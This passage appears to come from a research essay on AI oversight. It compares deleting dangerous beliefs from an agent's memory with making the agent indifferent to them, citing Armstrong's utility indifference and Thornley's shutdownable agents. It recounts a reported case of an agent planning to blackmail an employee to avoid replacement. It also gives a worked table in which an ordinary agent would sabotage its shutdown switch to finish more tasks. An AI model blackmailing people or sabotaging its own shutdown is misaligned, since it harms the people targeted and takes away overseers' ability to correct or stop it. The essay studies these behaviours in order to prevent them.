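Soares's four premises hold for some beliefs but not others, so the argument does not show that every deletion will fail. The table sorts beliefs by what else supports them once the overseer has removed their copies and descendants.

| Kind of belief | Example | Should a deletion hold against a capable agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary secret | A random 128-bit key | Yes |
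| Fact with few local grounds | The Lyon closure, if four documents are the only evidence | Yes, if the overseer finds and cuts every ground set |
| Fact with many grounds | A user's profession, after years of messages about work | Rarely, without deleting much of what makes the memory useful |
| Fact open to observation | Whether Lyon has any shifts in July | Only while the agent can't reach the sources |
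| General truth | The Earth is round | No |

A belief can move between these rows. In May, the agent has few grounds for believing that the Lyon closure will happen. It can observe the closure once it can see the July calendar, and the closure may be in the next model's weights after newspapers report it. A deletion that holds today can therefore fail later without any mistake by the overseer. Dwork and Naor's theorem is related, since a harmless record can become revealing when the right outside fact becomes available.

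The last row is the hardest for an overseer worried about dangerous agents. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the agent relies on knowing that people often give in to avoid exposure, and no edit to its files can remove that general knowledge. The agent can work out the plan to threaten Kyle from that knowledge and a few emails, which is probably one reason such plans kept coming back when Macar and colleagues deleted them.

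But the plan also needs a local fact, that Kyle is having an affair, which belongs in the second row. The overseer has a better chance of keeping that fact out of the agent's files than of keeping the plan out of its reasoning. In general, it makes sense to delete the most local and arbitrary premise that a dangerous conclusion depends on. That won't help if the agent can find something else to use against Kyle or his replacement.

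### Leaving the belief and changing what the agent does with it

Soares lists three ways developers can keep an AI from exploiting a dangerous truth: make the truth false, keep the AI from noticing it, or keep the AI from taking advantage of it. Deletion is meant to keep the AI from noticing. Indifference is closer to making the truth false, because it changes the agent's goals so that the fact no longer gives it a reason to misbehave.

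*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Hiding the detonator from the AI would be a form of deletion, and the AI might rediscover it. Armstrong instead proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it has nothing to gain by interfering with the explosives even if it knows all about them.

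*Utility vs Probability* explains why changing goals may be safer than planting a false belief, which might not be stable. Let $X$ be an event that the agent can't affect, and let $u$ be its utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action $\alpha$ is

$$P(X)\,u(\alpha, X) + P(\neg X)\,u(\alpha, \neg X).$$

Each utility appears only multiplied by a probability, so doubling the agent's utilities in the cases where $X$ happens has the same effect on its choices as doubling the odds of $X$. The agent acts as though it believed $X$ were more likely, while its actual belief stays accurate.

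Suppose the Lyon agent keeps all four clues, so the odds of closure are 1296 to 99. Instead of deleting anything, the company divides by 1,296 every cost that the agent would count if the plant closes. A wasted delivery, which really costs €9,000, now counts as about €7. The agent compares

$$\frac{1296}{1395} \times \frac{9000}{1296} \approx €6.5 \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{99}{1395} \times 1000 \approx €71,$$

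and accepts the chairs, just as it would if it had never seen the clues and put the closure at 1%. It has nothing to re-derive, because it already knows.

The first problem is that the company pays for the chairs. Accepting them has a true expected cost of about €8,400, while holding them would cost about €71. Perfect deletion would lead to the same loss, because an agent that knew nothing of the closure would also accept them. The loss comes from wanting the agent to act as if the plant were staying open, whichever method the company uses.

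New evidence can also overwhelm a fixed factor. If the agent finds the calendar empty, and an empty calendar is 1,000 times more likely when a plant is closing, it will act as though the probability of closure were 91%. The company could prevent this by giving no weight to the cases where Lyon closes. But the agent would then keep planning for an open plant whatever it saw, basing its decisions on the tiny chance that the calendar was wrong, much as if it held a false belief that no evidence could correct.

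The rescaling also works only if the agent can't affect the event. If the Lyon agent could influence the decision, it would have a reason to encourage the closure, because its mistakes would then carry almost no penalty.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers an agent whose goals people plan to replace and which could try to stop them. In his design, the agent fully pursues its old goals before the change and its new ones afterwards, and gains no utility from blocking or encouraging the change. One way to arrange this is to credit the agent with whatever utility it expects to lose. If it expects a score of 10 under its old goals and 4 after the change, it receives 6 when the change happens.

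An agent that loses nothing from the change has no reason to keep the change possible. It has no reason to report a fault in the switch that triggers the change, or to put a switch in a program it writes to do some of its work. Developers would have to add separate goals for these things, and then make sure that the additions didn't bring back a preference about the switch.

Thornley (2025) develops a related idea in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a course of events up to the moment of shutdown. He proves that such preferences, together with other conditions, lead an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is.

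Suppose an agent believes there is a 90% chance that its operators will switch it off today, and that otherwise they will do it on Friday. It can spend an hour sabotaging the switch, which would cut the chance of a shutdown today to 10%.

| | Tasks done if it stops today | Tasks done if it stops on Friday | Ordinary expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Sabotage the switch | 4 | 19 | 17.5 |

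An ordinary agent that wants to finish tasks would choose sabotage. An agent of Thornley's kind ignores the probabilities of stopping today and on Friday, and compares its options separately for each stopping time. In both cases it finishes one fewer task if it sabotages the switch, so it leaves the switch alone, and its overseer wouldn't need to delete the shutdown notice from its email.

A language agent's preferences come from a mixture of training and instructions, not from a utility function that an overseer can rescale. These designs therefore describe how developers might want an agent to behave more than a setting they can change. Training an agent to ignore a belief also runs into some of the difficulties Soares describes, because the agent may ignore it only in the kinds of situation that training covered. He gives the example of a person taught never to hurt anyone, who may still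 drop a bomb on a city if the act is described differently.

Indifference also does nothing for privacy, because an agent that never acts on a diagnosis still leaves it in the files, where a thief or a curious colleague could read it. A patient who asks the agent to forget the diagnosis usually wants that record removed.
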